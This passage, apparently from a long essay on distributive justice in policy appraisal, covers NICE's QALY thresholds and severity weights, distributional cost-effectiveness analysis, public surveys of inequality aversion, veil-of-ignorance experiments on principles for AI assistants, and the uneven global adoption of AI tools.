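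But the weights apply to costs as well. If the owners pay for the wall themselves, its weighted cost falls to about $210,000, and it passes easily. The wall fails the weighted test only if people on ordinary incomes pay to protect richer people's property. A critic can reply that the government should build the wall anyway and redistribute through taxes, but that is a separate dispute about who should redistribute. Kind and Aerts, who studied flood protection, argue that unweighted analysis disadvantages the poor because it ignores how large a loss is compared with what a household has to live on.

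Even if everyone agrees on the weights, analysts still have to work out who gains, because the people who first benefit from a project may not keep the benefit. If a faster bus route lets landlords charge higher rents, some of the gain passes from poor passengers to landlords, and an analyst who weights all of it as a gain to the poor will overstate its value. Batley looked for reliable estimates of how much of the benefit from transport projects passes to landowners, workers and consumers, and found none that an appraisal could readily use.

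## How health systems weigh gains to the sickest and the disadvantaged

Health economists avoid one problem with money measures by counting benefits in units of health. A year of good health then counts the same for a cleaner as for a banker, whatever either could pay for it. They use these units in health technology assessment, the official evaluation of whether a treatment is worth its cost to a health system. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out these assessments, and its guidance on medicines binds the National Health Service (NHS).

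### QALYs and the care that new treatments displace

Health gains are usually measured in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent. Economists multiply each year by a health score, where full health is 1 and death is 0, so two years at 0.5 make one QALY. The scores usually come from a questionnaire in which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. NICE turns the answers into one number with a "value set", which researchers build by asking members of the public how good or bad different states of health would be.

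The choice of quality-of-life values affects which patients gain. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a post for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), Lamb (2026) announced that NICE had adopted a new set. Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026) explain in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?* that the new values lie closer to 1, the value of full health. Suppose an illness used to score 0.5 and now scores 0.6. Restoring someone with the illness to full health for ten years now gains 4 QALYs instead of 5, while keeping someone alive with it for ten more years gains 6 instead of 5. Lamb therefore warned that patients could lose access to medicines that improve quality of life without extending it.

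To judge a treatment's value for money, economists calculate

cost per QALY = extra cost compared with current care / QALYs gained compared with current care.

NICE compares the result with a threshold. In April 2026 its standard range for new medicines rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. NICE usually rejects medicines that cost more than this per QALY, although its committees also consider other evidence.

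The threshold matters to people who never take the medicine. If the NHS has a fixed budget, the money for a new treatment comes out of other care, and other patients lose the health that this care would have given them. The net effect on total health is

net gain = QALYs gained − extra cost / *k*,

where *k* is what it costs the NHS to produce one QALY through the care it gives up. Suppose a medicine gives a patient one QALY for £45,000. If *k* is £20,000, other patients lose 2.25 QALYs and total health falls by 1.25. If *k* is £35,000, they lose about 1.3 QALYs and total health falls by about 0.3.

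Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues (2017), in *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns*, call the aim of maximising total health "quasi-utilitarian". This aim gives every QALY equal weight, whoever gets it, but counts only health.

A threshold equal to *k* would approve exactly the treatments that raise total health. The government had other reasons for the 2026 increase. According to NICE (2025), the new range is meant to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* links it to the trade deal. Neither reason suggests that *k* has risen. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. If *k* is below the new range, these medicines may take more health from other patients than they provide, unless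 the NHS also gets more money. Under the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations*, ministers will have a limited power to set the threshold.

*15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports the industry's estimate of how many people gain. The people who lose are much harder to count, because nobody can usually tell which operation or nurse's post a particular medicine displaced.

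### NICE's severity modifier

Since January 2022 NICE has given extra weight to QALYs for people with severe conditions. It defines severity as the future health that patients lose under current care, compared with the general population of the same age and sex. Let *E* be the number of QALYs that the general population can expect over the rest of their lives, and *C* the number that patients can expect. Then

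absolute shortfall = *E* − *C*, and

proportional shortfall = (*E* − *C*) / *E*.

Both *E* and *C* count distant years for less than near ones. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) gives the cut-offs:

| Weight on each QALY | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 0.85 to 0.95 |
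| 1.7 | At least 18 QALYs | At least 0.95 |

If the two shortfalls point to different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

The medicine that gives one QALY for £45,000 is too expensive without extra weight. A weight of 1.2 lowers its cost to 45,000 / 1.2 = £37,500 per weighted QALY, which is still too much. A weight of 1.7 lowers it to about £26,500, so only the top weight brings the medicine within the range.

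This applies prioritarianism to health, since a QALY counts for more when the patient's prospects are worse. But NICE gives extra weight only to QALYs gained by patients who receive the new treatment. QALYs lost by patients whose care is displaced always have a weight of 1, although some of those patients may be just as ill.

Three invented patients show how the two shortfalls work together.

| Patient | *E* | *C* | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight |
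|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 24 | 11 | 13 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Person in their fifties | 14 | 3 | 11 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Person in their seventies | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.88 | 1.2 |

The person in their fifties loses more QALYs than the oldest patient and a larger share of their future than the child, yet gets no extra weight. Proportional shortfall, which the Netherlands has used to measure severity, ranks the person in their seventies as the most severe case and the child as the least. Absolute shortfall, which Norway has used, reverses that order. NICE's combination of the two gives extra weight to the youngest and the oldest, but can leave out people in between.

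Neither shortfall accounts for the life a patient has already had. A prioritarian who cares about whole lives would put the child first, because the person in their seventies has had decades that the child may never have. Proportional shortfall better suits someone who gives priority to people whose prospects are bleak now.

In *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues found the same influence of age in real decisions. Among the earlier decisions they examined, absolute shortfall exceeded 18 QALYs only where patients started treatment before age 20. From about age 62, people in the general population expect fewer than 12 remaining QALYs, so older patients can normally qualify only through the proportional measure.

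The weights also jump at the cut-offs, much as a sufficientarian's do at the threshold for having enough. Dabrafenib with trametinib, a drug combination for advanced lung cancer, had a proportional shortfall just under the 0.85 cut-off and got no extra weight. NICE recommended it anyway, but an equally small difference could lead it to reject another medicine.

### Keeping the average weight the same

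NICE chose the weights of 1.2 and 1.7, and their cut-offs, so that the new system would displace no more care for other patients than the one it replaced, rather than deriving them from a theory of how much severity matters. Under the old end-of-life rule, QALYs counted about 1.7 times as much if patients had less than two years to live and the treatment extended life by at least three months. NICE had found little evidence that the public values such treatments more than others, but better evidence that it supports helping people with severe conditions. It therefore extended the extra weight to a wider range of illnesses, but kept the average weight roughly the same to avoid displacing more care.

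NICE averaged the weights across decisions, so a medicine for 50 patients counted as much as one for 50,000, although the second could displace far more care. Wailoo and colleagues call this a "pragmatic simplification". An unchanged average weight is therefore only rough evidence that other patients lose the same amount of care as before.

By that standard the modifier has worked as NICE intended. Wailoo and colleagues examined 91 decisions made under it up to August 2024. NICE applied no extra weight in 59 (64.8%), a weight of 1.2 in 22 (24.2%) and a weight of 1.7 in 10 (11.0%). The average weight was 1.125, compared with 1.116 when the researchers applied the same system to 464 earlier decisions. They later reported a running average of 1.116 by early 2026.

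Companies seem to claim the modifier less often than these figures suggest. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals*, by consultants at Lumanity, found that companies claimed it in 38 of 280 appraisals published from 2023 to 2026. The two counts are hard to compare, because one appraisal can contain several decisions and Wailoo and colleagues left out decisions for which they had no shortfall figures.

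Some patients gained from the change and others lost. NICE judged that 22 of the 91 decisions would have met the old end-of-life rule. Seven of these still got a weight of 1.7, but 14 got only 1.2 and one got no extra weight. Of the other 69 decisions, 11 gained a weight they would not have had before, including some for people with cystic fibrosis and chronic hepatitis D.

ABPI's *Understanding medicines access* calls for lower cut-offs and an end to cost neutrality, so that the weights reflect how much the public wants to help people with severe illness. The ABPI's members would earn more if NICE agreed, but the argument has some force. Matching the old average preserves whatever priority the end-of-life rule happened to give, and NICE has commissioned research into what the public would prefer. However, even if the public wanted larger weights, they would still leave less for other patients.

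Some of the benefit of the extra weight may also go to companies instead of patients. With a limit of £35,000 per QALY, a weight of 1.7 lets a company charge up to £59,500 for each QALY its medicine provides. If the company would have sold it for £35,000 per QALY anyway, patients get the same treatment, the company earns more, and the NHS has less for everyone else. As with the bus route that lets landlords raise rents, an evaluator has to ask who keeps the gain. The weight helps severely ill people when it gets them a medicine they would otherwise have gone without, or encourages companies to develop one.

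NICE makes a much larger allowance for rarity. For some treatments of ultra-rare diseases it accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, up to ten times its former standard range. NICE's explanation is that it is difficult to develop medicines and gather evidence for very few patients. That may be a good reason to pay more for research, but it is not a prioritarian one, since a patient with a rare disease is no worse off than one who is equally ill with a common disease.

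### Severity and social disadvantage

Cookson and colleagues treat priority for the severely ill and the reduction of social inequalities in health as separate aims, since a rich person with a deadly cancer can qualify for the top severity weight while a poor person with moderate arthritis gets none. The severity modifier serves only the first aim, because it compares patients with everyone of their age and sex, rich or poor.

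That comparison hides large differences. In *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015) estimated that men in the most deprived fifth of areas in England could expect about 60 QALYs from birth, compared with about 72 in the least deprived fifth.

NICE can take such inequalities into account in other ways. It allowed a higher price for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease partly because of health inequalities, and in May 2025 it added guidance on them to its evaluation manual.

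An effective treatment can still widen the health gap between rich and poor if disadvantaged people live far from clinics or find it harder to complete the treatment. It can also widen the gap if the money for it comes from services that poor people rely on most. A programme that seems to favour poor people may then leave them no better off, or worse off.

Researchers have two main ways to trace these effects. Extended cost-effectiveness analysis, used mostly in poorer countries, reports each income group's gains in health and in protection from ruinous medical bills. Cookson and colleagues describe a study of a tax that would raise cigarette prices in China by half. Over 50 years, the poorest fifth of the population would gain 79 million years of life and the richest fifth 11 million. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis reports which social groups gain and lose health, including the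 health they lose when funding a program displaces other care.

### Two ways to remind people about a test

Asaria and colleagues demonstrated the distributional method on England's bowel cancer screening programme, which posts a test kit to people aged 60 to 74 every two years. About 73% of women returned the kit in the least deprived areas that had few residents from the Indian subcontinent, compared with 38% of men in the most deprived areas that had the most such residents.

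The researchers compared two ways of raising uptake. A basic reminder letter to everyone would cost £3.50 per person and raise uptake by 6 percentage points. A more personal letter with an information pack would cost £7 per person and raise uptake by 12 points, but would go only to people in the more deprived areas and in the areas with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent.

Their calculation for a million people went as follows:

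1. They estimated how many QALYs each group could expect from birth without screening. The groups differed by sex, by the deprivation of their area and by its share of residents from the Indian subcontinent.
2. They used each group's uptake of the test, and of the follow-up examination, to estimate its gain in health.
3. They converted costs into lost health at £20,000 per QALY. Standard screening cost £72 million, which meant 3,600 QALYs of displaced care.
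4. They divided this loss equally among the population. A group with 10% of the people lost 360 QALYs.

| | Average QALYs expected from birth | Gap between the healthiest and least healthy |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 69.260 | 10.986 |
| Standard screening | 69.300 | 11.031 |
| Targeted reminder | 69.301 | 11.027 |
| Universal reminder | 69.302 | 11.033 |

Screening improved health in every group, but it helped the healthiest groups most and so widened the gap. Only someone who objects to inequality in itself would see anything good in cancelling screening. The choice between the reminders is harder because the universal letter produces about 1,000 more QALYs in total, while the targeted one does more for people in the most deprived areas.

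The targeted letter costs twice as much and is twice as effective, but it goes to about half as many people, so both plans persuade about the same number to take the test. The universal letter probably produces more health because people in richer areas live longer if they avoid cancer and are more likely to attend the follow-up examination. Maximising QALYs can favour people who are already healthier, because they have more healthy years to gain.

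Asaria and colleagues then applied the Atkinson formula to health. The targeted letter becomes the better choice when the priority parameter exceeds about 8, and they cite a survey of the English public that estimated it at about 11. These numbers are much larger than the 0.25 at which Broad overtakes Premium in the launch example, but the groups' health differs much less than the well-being levels in that example, which run from 10 to 80. At a parameter of 8, a small gain to a man in the most deprived fifth counts about four times as much as the same gain to a man in the least deprived fifth, compared with only 1.2 times as much at a parameter of 1. A developer therefore cannot apply a parameter from a health study to a different scale of well-being.

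The answer also depends on who loses the displaced care. With a parameter of 7 and equal shares of the loss, the universal letter is best. If the healthiest group bears the whole loss, the targeted letter is best. If the least healthy group bears it, standard screening with no extra letter is best, and at a parameter of 30 it would be better not to screen at all. Asaria and colleagues admit that they assumed equal shares for convenience, without evidence. They tested the assumption with these extreme cases, but even a less extreme division could matter when the options are this close.

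Evaluators must also decide which inequalities are unfair. Women can expect more healthy years than men, and an evaluator may not consider that unfair. If the evaluator doesn't consider the differences between rich and poor areas unfair either, the universal letter is best at every level of priority that Asaria and colleagues tested.

### Mostly good news, possibly by selection

Published studies rarely report a conflict between total health and equality. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age* (Cookson, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) discusses a review of 54 studies that examined both fairness and cost. The programme improved equity in 78% of them and worsened it in 6%. *Methodological heterogeneity and equity challenges of distributional cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 studies that used the distributional method. In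 24 of them, at least one programme both raised total health and reduced inequality.

The published studies don't establish that new health technology usually helps the disadvantaged most. Cookson and colleagues suspect publication bias, since researchers may be more likely to study fairness when they expect a good result. They also suspect that researchers look harder at who benefits from a new technology than at who loses the care it displaces. Yuan and colleagues don't list publication bias among their review's limitations, but their figures support the second suspicion. Only five of the 28 studies tested different assumptions about who bears the loss, and in the bowel-screening case, changing that assumption changed the best option.

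In a Ugandan study of cervical cancer screening, only 30% of women had access at first. Extending a single lifetime test to more women improved both total health and equality. Testing women two or three times raised total health further but widened the gap between those who got screening and those who didn't. A developer faces a similar choice when it can either improve a product for its current users or offer the existing version to new ones.

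Missing data may also limit what researchers choose to study. Steijger, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) found in *Challenges and Limitations in Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* that reliable health figures for different social groups are often unavailable, especially in poor countries, and that few policymakers know the method.

None of Yuan and colleagues' examples is an AI tool. York Health Economics Consortium's *Publications* includes a November 2026 cost-effectiveness model of GI Genius, an AI tool that helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy. The study concerns patients in England who already have symptoms. Its stated aim is to estimate economic and clinical effects, with no mention of social groups.

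The bowel-screening figures show why a distributional analysis of such a tool would be useful. Suppose the NHS used it for colonoscopies that follow a positive screening test. In the group of women with 73% uptake, 85% of those invited for a colonoscopy attend, so the tool could help about 62% of the women who would test positive if screened. In the group of men with 38% uptake, 75% attend, so it could help only about 29%. Even if the tool worked equally well on everyone, it would reach these women about twice as often as these men.

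NICE's special rules might not correct for this. The higher threshold applies only to technology appraisals, so an AI tool assessed through another programme would not get it. The severity modifier is also hard to apply to diagnosis and prevention, as *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines* (2026) notes. Most people who are screened are healthy, so an evaluator would have to decide whose shortfall counts.

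### Enough health, or enough health care

Sufficientarianism has a smaller place in these methods. NICE measures shortfalls much as a sufficientarian would, with the normal health of the patient's age group as the threshold. But it uses them only to choose a weight, which it applies to the patient's whole gain. Asaria and colleagues mention indices of "health poverty", which measure how far people fall below a reference level, though they don't calculate one for the screening options.

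Their figures allow a rough test of the "enough for everyone" standard. If enough health means 65 QALYs from birth, only the groups in the most deprived fifth of areas fall short on average. No option raises any of these groups to 65, so the options tie on the number of groups below it. The targeted letter leaves the smallest total shortfall, because it does most for the most deprived areas.

Health systems come closer to sufficientarianism when they guarantee a package of services to everyone they cover. Cookson and colleagues describe a strict version in which an HIV programme must offer a treatment to all eligible patients or to none. This prevents a two-tier service, but if the budget is too small to treat everyone, patients the programme could have helped get nothing.

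A benefit package can also serve a purely utilitarian aim, if officials fill it with whatever produces the most QALYs for the money. To be sufficientarian, officials would have to start from the level of health or care each person needs, and pay more where necessary to bring people up to it. Offering everyone the same service is not enough. England's screening programme posted the same kit to people in rich and poor areas, and far fewer of those in poor areas sent it back.

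## How much extra weight people think the worse off should get

Parfit told prioritarians to use their judgement, and NICE chose severity weights that kept an old average. Many economists would rather ask the public. If most people accepted similar trade-offs between a larger total and a larger share for the worse off, evaluators would have a reason to prefer one priority parameter to another, but so far people's answers differ widely. *Eliciting Trade-Offs Between Equity and Efficiency* (Cadham and Prosser, 2023) reviewed 77 papers covering 29 countries and found mixed preferences for equity.

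### Choosing between health programmes

The most common method asks people to choose between two programmes that favour different groups. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) used starting levels of 62 years of full health for the poorest fifth of people and 74 for the richest fifth. Programme A would add seven years for the richest and three for the poorest. Programme B would add three for the richest and eight for the poorest. Respondents then made six more choices, with a smaller gain for the poorest under B each time. The point at which someone switches from B to A shows how much total health they would give up to help the poorest.

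Of the 244 people in the analysis, 51% gave the poorest group extra but limited weight, and only 3% simply maximised total health. Another 16% favoured the richest group. A further 27% were willing to level down, choosing an option that gave the richest four years less than the alternative did and the poorest no more. The median inequality-aversion parameter was 10.95, which means a small gain to the poorest fifth counted about seven times as much as the same gain to the richest.

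This figure is less precise than its published confidence interval, 10.95 to 10.95, suggests. The median respondent chose B when B gave the poorest four years and A when B gave them three, so the researchers assumed indifference at three and a half. Under the Atkinson formula, the parameter would be about 7.4 if the point of indifference were four years, and infinite if it were three. The interval accounts for which respondents were sampled but not for the gaps between the questions.

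Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, asked Americans a version of the same questions and found a median parameter of 9.1. The median American switched at the same point as the median English respondent, and the American parameter is lower than the English one only because the researchers assumed different starting levels, 58 and 72 years.

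The American answers were also more polarised, with 33% favouring the richest group and 41% levelling down. But Shimamoto and colleagues dropped 525 of 965 respondents for inconsistent answers, and 65% of those who remained chose the same programme all seven times. They acknowledge that some may have wanted to finish quickly. In another US survey, which screened respondents more strictly, the median respondent was prioritarian and the answers were not polarised in this way.

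### Separating ill health from poverty

In these surveys the less healthy group is also the poorer one, so nobody can tell whether respondents are favouring the sick or the poor. In *Aversion to Health Inequality*, Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023) separated the two by asking 337 people in the UK to divide a budget between three imaginary individuals. Each individual gained a different number of healthy years from the same amount of money, so giving more to those who gained least lowered the total number of healthy years. In the first ten rounds participants knew nothing else about the individuals, and in the next ten they also saw each individual's income.

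No participant simply maximised total health. The researchers estimated a parameter of 1.4 from everyone's pooled choices in the first ten rounds, but when they estimated one for each person, the median was 3.2 and the middle 80% of estimates ranged from 0.7 to 104. Once participants could see incomes, they gave little extra weight to the poor on average: 72% did not clearly favour either rich or poor, 23% gave the poorest individual more health than the richest, and 5% did the reverse.

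*How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* (McNamara, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 15 earlier UK studies. Eight found aversion to health inequality, two found none and five had mixed results. The highest inequality aversion parameter, 28.9, came from Dolan and Tsuchiya. Robson and colleagues suggest that people may give more egalitarian answers to an interviewer than on a website. Robson's survey also included a video that encouraged careful thought, and Dolan and Tsuchiya's finer answer categories allowed more extreme views.

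| Study | Were the less healthy also poorer? | Priority parameter | Weight on a gain to the less healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolan and Tsuchiya, 2011 | Yes | 28.9 | 166 |
| Robson and colleagues, 2016 | Yes | 10.95 | 7 |
| Shimamoto and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | 9.1 | 7 |
| Edlin and colleagues, 2012 | Not stated to respondents | 5.8–7.6 | 2.8–3.9 |
| Robson and colleagues, 2023, median person | No | 3.2 | 1.8 |
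| Robson and colleagues, 2023, pooled | No | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The last two weights apply the 2023 parameters to the English starting levels of 62 and 74 years. The weights differ enough to change decisions. In the bowel-screening example, where the tipping point was about 8, the weight from the 2016 survey favours the targeted letter, while both weights from the 2023 experiment favour the universal one. An evaluator could add a separate weight for poverty, but participants in 2023 gave the poorest of three people only about 20% more weight than the richest.

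### Severity, before and after learning who loses

The Office of Health Economics surveyed 990 people for *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, using person trade-offs. Person trade-offs measure how many mildly ill people would have to benefit for respondents to consider it as good as helping a given number of severely ill people. If they consider helping 17 mildly ill people as good as helping 10 severely ill people, the severely ill get a weight of 1.7.

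Respondents considered an illness severe once it took about 50% of a patient's expected future health, while NICE starts giving extra weight at 85%. The weight respondents gave rose quickly and levelled off at about 1.7 once patients lost more than 65%. That matches NICE's top weight, so respondents and NICE disagree mainly about where extra weight should begin.

The ABPI, the drug industry body that wants lower cut-offs, commissioned and funded the study. The results may still be right, but they don't justify raising weights for new medicines alone. The survey measured weights against patients who lose only 20% of their future health. Many patients whose care is displaced may be much sicker than that, and by the public's standard their losses should get extra weight too.

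NICE tried group deliberation instead. It recruited 30 members of the public for four workshops between July and September 2025. The workshops lasted ten hours in total and included discussions with experts. At the start, many participants accepted giving extra weight to severe illness, and very few realised that paying for a new treatment displaces other care.

Learning this changed many participants' views. Some now wanted the most benefit from a limited budget, while others thought it unfair for people to lose care because they were less severely ill. Many concluded that NICE should use the extra weight infrequently, for highly effective treatments. Participants found the existing weights and cut-offs arbitrary but could not agree on whether to change them. Most also opposed extra weight for conditions that affect disadvantaged groups, although a few younger participants from ethnic minorities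 strongly supported it. That opposition is hard to reconcile with a sevenfold weight for the poorest fifth, but it fits the 2023 experiment, in which most people ignored income.

Thirty people are too few to represent a country, and their views were still inconsistent after deliberation. Some wanted NICE to raise its general price threshold, which would displace more of the care they were worried about. Even so, the workshops give a reason to distrust surveys that don't mention who would lose out. A developer that asked customers whether poorer users should get a cheaper service would learn little unless it also told them who would pay for it.

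### Money and satisfaction with life

Other experiments use money. In a "leaky bucket" experiment, people say how much of a transfer from a rich person to a poor one can be lost before it stops being worthwhile. If the rich person has ten times the poor person's income, someone with an inequality-aversion parameter of 1 for income would accept losing up to 90% of a small transfer, and someone with a parameter of 0.1 only about 20%. *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* reports that these experiments give values close to zero. Researchers get much higher values when they ask people to choose between whole income distributions, for example on behalf of an imaginary grandchild. People may object more to taking money from someone than to living in an unequal society.

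Neither kind of answer gives a priority parameter for well-being, because a utilitarian could also accept a 90% loss on the basis of diminishing marginal utility. To find out whether people give priority to the worse off as such, researchers have to ask about well-being itself.

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, did this with 300 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of five lives, which they typically rated 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 out of 10 for satisfaction. They then decided whether they would give up a middling life for a gamble between a better one and a worse one. Later, as policymakers, they chose between giving everyone the middling life and a policy that would make some people better off and others worse off. They knew the policy would affect them too, though they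 didn't know how.

When choosing for themselves, the median participant accepted a one-in-five risk of the worse life but not an even chance. When choosing as a policymaker, the median participant accepted one person in ten ending up worse off but not one in five. Excluding choices that involved death, 87% of participants were averse to inequality, and 73% were more averse to it than to personal risk. Political views made no detectable difference.

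Harsanyi's units of well-being already include people's caution about risks in their own lives, so a utilitarian using his scale should treat the personal and the policy choices alike. Most participants did not, which suggests that they give some priority to the worse off, or object to inequality, even on Harsanyi's scale. But they may instead be more careful with other people's lives than with their own. The estimates shrank when Cooper and colleagues allowed for people's tendency to exaggerate small probabilities.

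No single Atkinson parameter fits these answers. The median policy choice implies a parameter of about 3 for lives rated 2, 4 and 6, and about 7 for lives rated 6, 8 and 10. If the well-being levels in the launch example were satisfaction scores multiplied by ten, either parameter would favour Basic.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Participants answered the policy question behind a veil of ignorance, meaning they did not know their own place in the outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) suggested choosing principles for AI this way and expected people to lean towards equality or priority for the worse off. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 people.

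Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, although the other three members were really bots. Some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had good fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

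In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as without it. They were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in two larger studies, and 4.5 times as high when participants knew that the others were bots. In a fifth study, participants saw charts of the results, with the principles labeled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect. The words "most disadvantaged" may therefore have influenced the earlier choices. Weidinger and colleagues suggest instead that people need a verbal description to reason about a moral principle.

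The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had first chosen to help the worst-off would now lose by doing so again. Of these, 66% repeated their choice if they had first made it behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had known their position. Of the people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil, only 29% repeated that choice when they would lose by it.

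These studies cannot show how much weight the worse off should get, because anyone from a mild prioritarian to a follower of maximin could choose to help the most disadvantaged, as could a sufficientarian. When the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer gave groups more options behind a veil of ignorance, the groups most often chose to maximise total income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst-off. This principle combines a utilitarian sum with a sufficiency line. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents favoured the same principle and agreed on it more often than people had, but the results varied with the underlying model and the language used to describe each agent.

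Language models are also sensitive to the form of the question. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) asked four models, now old, to divide goods between people. The models rarely produced the most equal division, which human subjects often chose. Yet when given a menu of divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked equal ones. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that models' preferences in standard economic tests did not consistently predict their behaviour in games about shared resources. A developer should not assume that a model will divide things according to its stated view of fairness, or use that view as a substitute for asking people.

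### Can public opinion settle a moral weight?

A majority can be wrong about what the worse off are owed, which is one reason to doubt that public opinion should set the weight. If it did, a poor person's claim would weaken whenever the public became less sympathetic. Some survey respondents also hold views that few philosophers would defend, such as levelling down. People may not have settled views either. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that studies of kidney allocation find substantial instability in individual responses. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evidence about choices cannot conclusively settle a debate about values.

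One reason to consult the public is legitimacy. Somebody has to choose a weight, and Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI developers should not build in values simply because they personally hold them. A fair public process can justify using a weight even if nobody can prove it is correct. Surveys may also provide moral evidence. Philosophers already appeal to intuitions about cases such as Dolores and Felicity, and it would be odd to count their intuitions but ignore those of informed members of the public. A utilitarian can reply that thousands of people may make the same mistake, such as treating units of well-being like units of money.

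Public opinion seems more useful for ruling out weights than for choosing one. People who simply maximised health made up 3% of the English sample, 1% of the American one and none of the 337 people in the 2023 experiment. An evaluator who gives every unit of health equal weight may be right, but can't claim to follow public opinion. Anyone who wants a particular number still has to decide which questions to trust, and that choice alone can move the weight from 1.3 to 7. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2025), NICE will consider what its research on severity means for its methods, within government policy and the rules on spending public money, rather than adopt the public's answer automatically.

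## Who has gained and lost from AI in use so far

The weight given to the worse off affects a decision only when the option with the largest total welfare is not also the best for them. If an AI tool helped everyone and nobody had a better use for the money, none of the three rules would oppose it, whether the public favoured a weight of 1.3 or 7. We need evidence to tell how often real AI tools create a conflict. Companies publish figures on who uses their products, economists estimate which jobs AI could replace or improve, and some researchers have tested AI tools in workplaces, schools and clinics.

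### Use in rich and poor countries

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use a generative AI product in each quarter. For the first quarter of 2026, its estimates were 27.5% in the Global North, which consists mainly of rich countries, and 15.4% in the Global South (Microsoft, 2026). The second-quarter estimates were 28.8% and 16.2%, and 18.8% worldwide, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

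Microsoft describes the gap between the North and the South as widening, and it did grow from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. But use grew by about 5% in both groups, so people in the North remained just under 1.8 times as likely to use AI. The figures also imply that the South has about four fifths of the world's working-age people and about two thirds of its AI users. Roughly 70% of the quarter's new users were in the South. A prioritarian would care less about the gap itself than about whether a cheaper or more suitable product could have reached more people there.

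Countries within each group differ a great deal. Microsoft's first-quarter estimates for Africa, reported by iAfrica, include 23.1% for South Africa, about 15% for Namibia and Botswana, and 10.1% for Nigeria. In the second quarter the United States was at 33.0% and Singapore at 64.3%. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the company adjusts its own usage data for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The estimates are probably least reliable where few people use Microsoft's software.

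OpenAI gives a more hopeful account. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that since July 2023 the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) goes further and says that the adoption gap is closing.

Neither finding shows that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed. If use rose from 2% to 8% in a poor country and from 20% to 50% in a rich one, it would grow faster in the poor country, but the gap would widen from 18 percentage points to 42. OpenAI's later claim relies on changes in how countries rank by messages sent per person. A country can climb this ranking without getting closer to the leaders, and its climb moves at least one other country down. The biggest climbers were Peru, Uruguay and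 Costa Rica, none of which is among the world's poorest. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives each country's rank but not its amount of use, so outsiders can't check whether the gap has narrowed.

Microsoft's measure also counts a person who asks one question the same as a person who works with AI all day. The gaps look larger when companies measure how much people use AI. In September 2025 Anthropic found that use of its chatbot Claude was 4.6 times as high in Singapore as expected from the country's working-age population, and 0.2 times as high in Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria, while Microsoft estimates that people in Singapore are only about six times as likely to use AI at all. Claude is a single product, though, and Nigerians may prefer its rivals. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* compares more than 70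 countries by how much reasoning ChatGPT does for each user, a sign of how hard the questions are. The figure was three times as high in the leading countries as in the lagging ones.

Income explains part of the pattern. Anthropic (2026) found that a country with 1% more GDP per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person. But when Strauss (2026) reanalysed the data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, income did not explain the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If that is right, a developer can't assume that growth will make use in these countries as high as in richer ones, and has more reason to look at obstacles such as price or weak performance in some languages.

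### Who the users are

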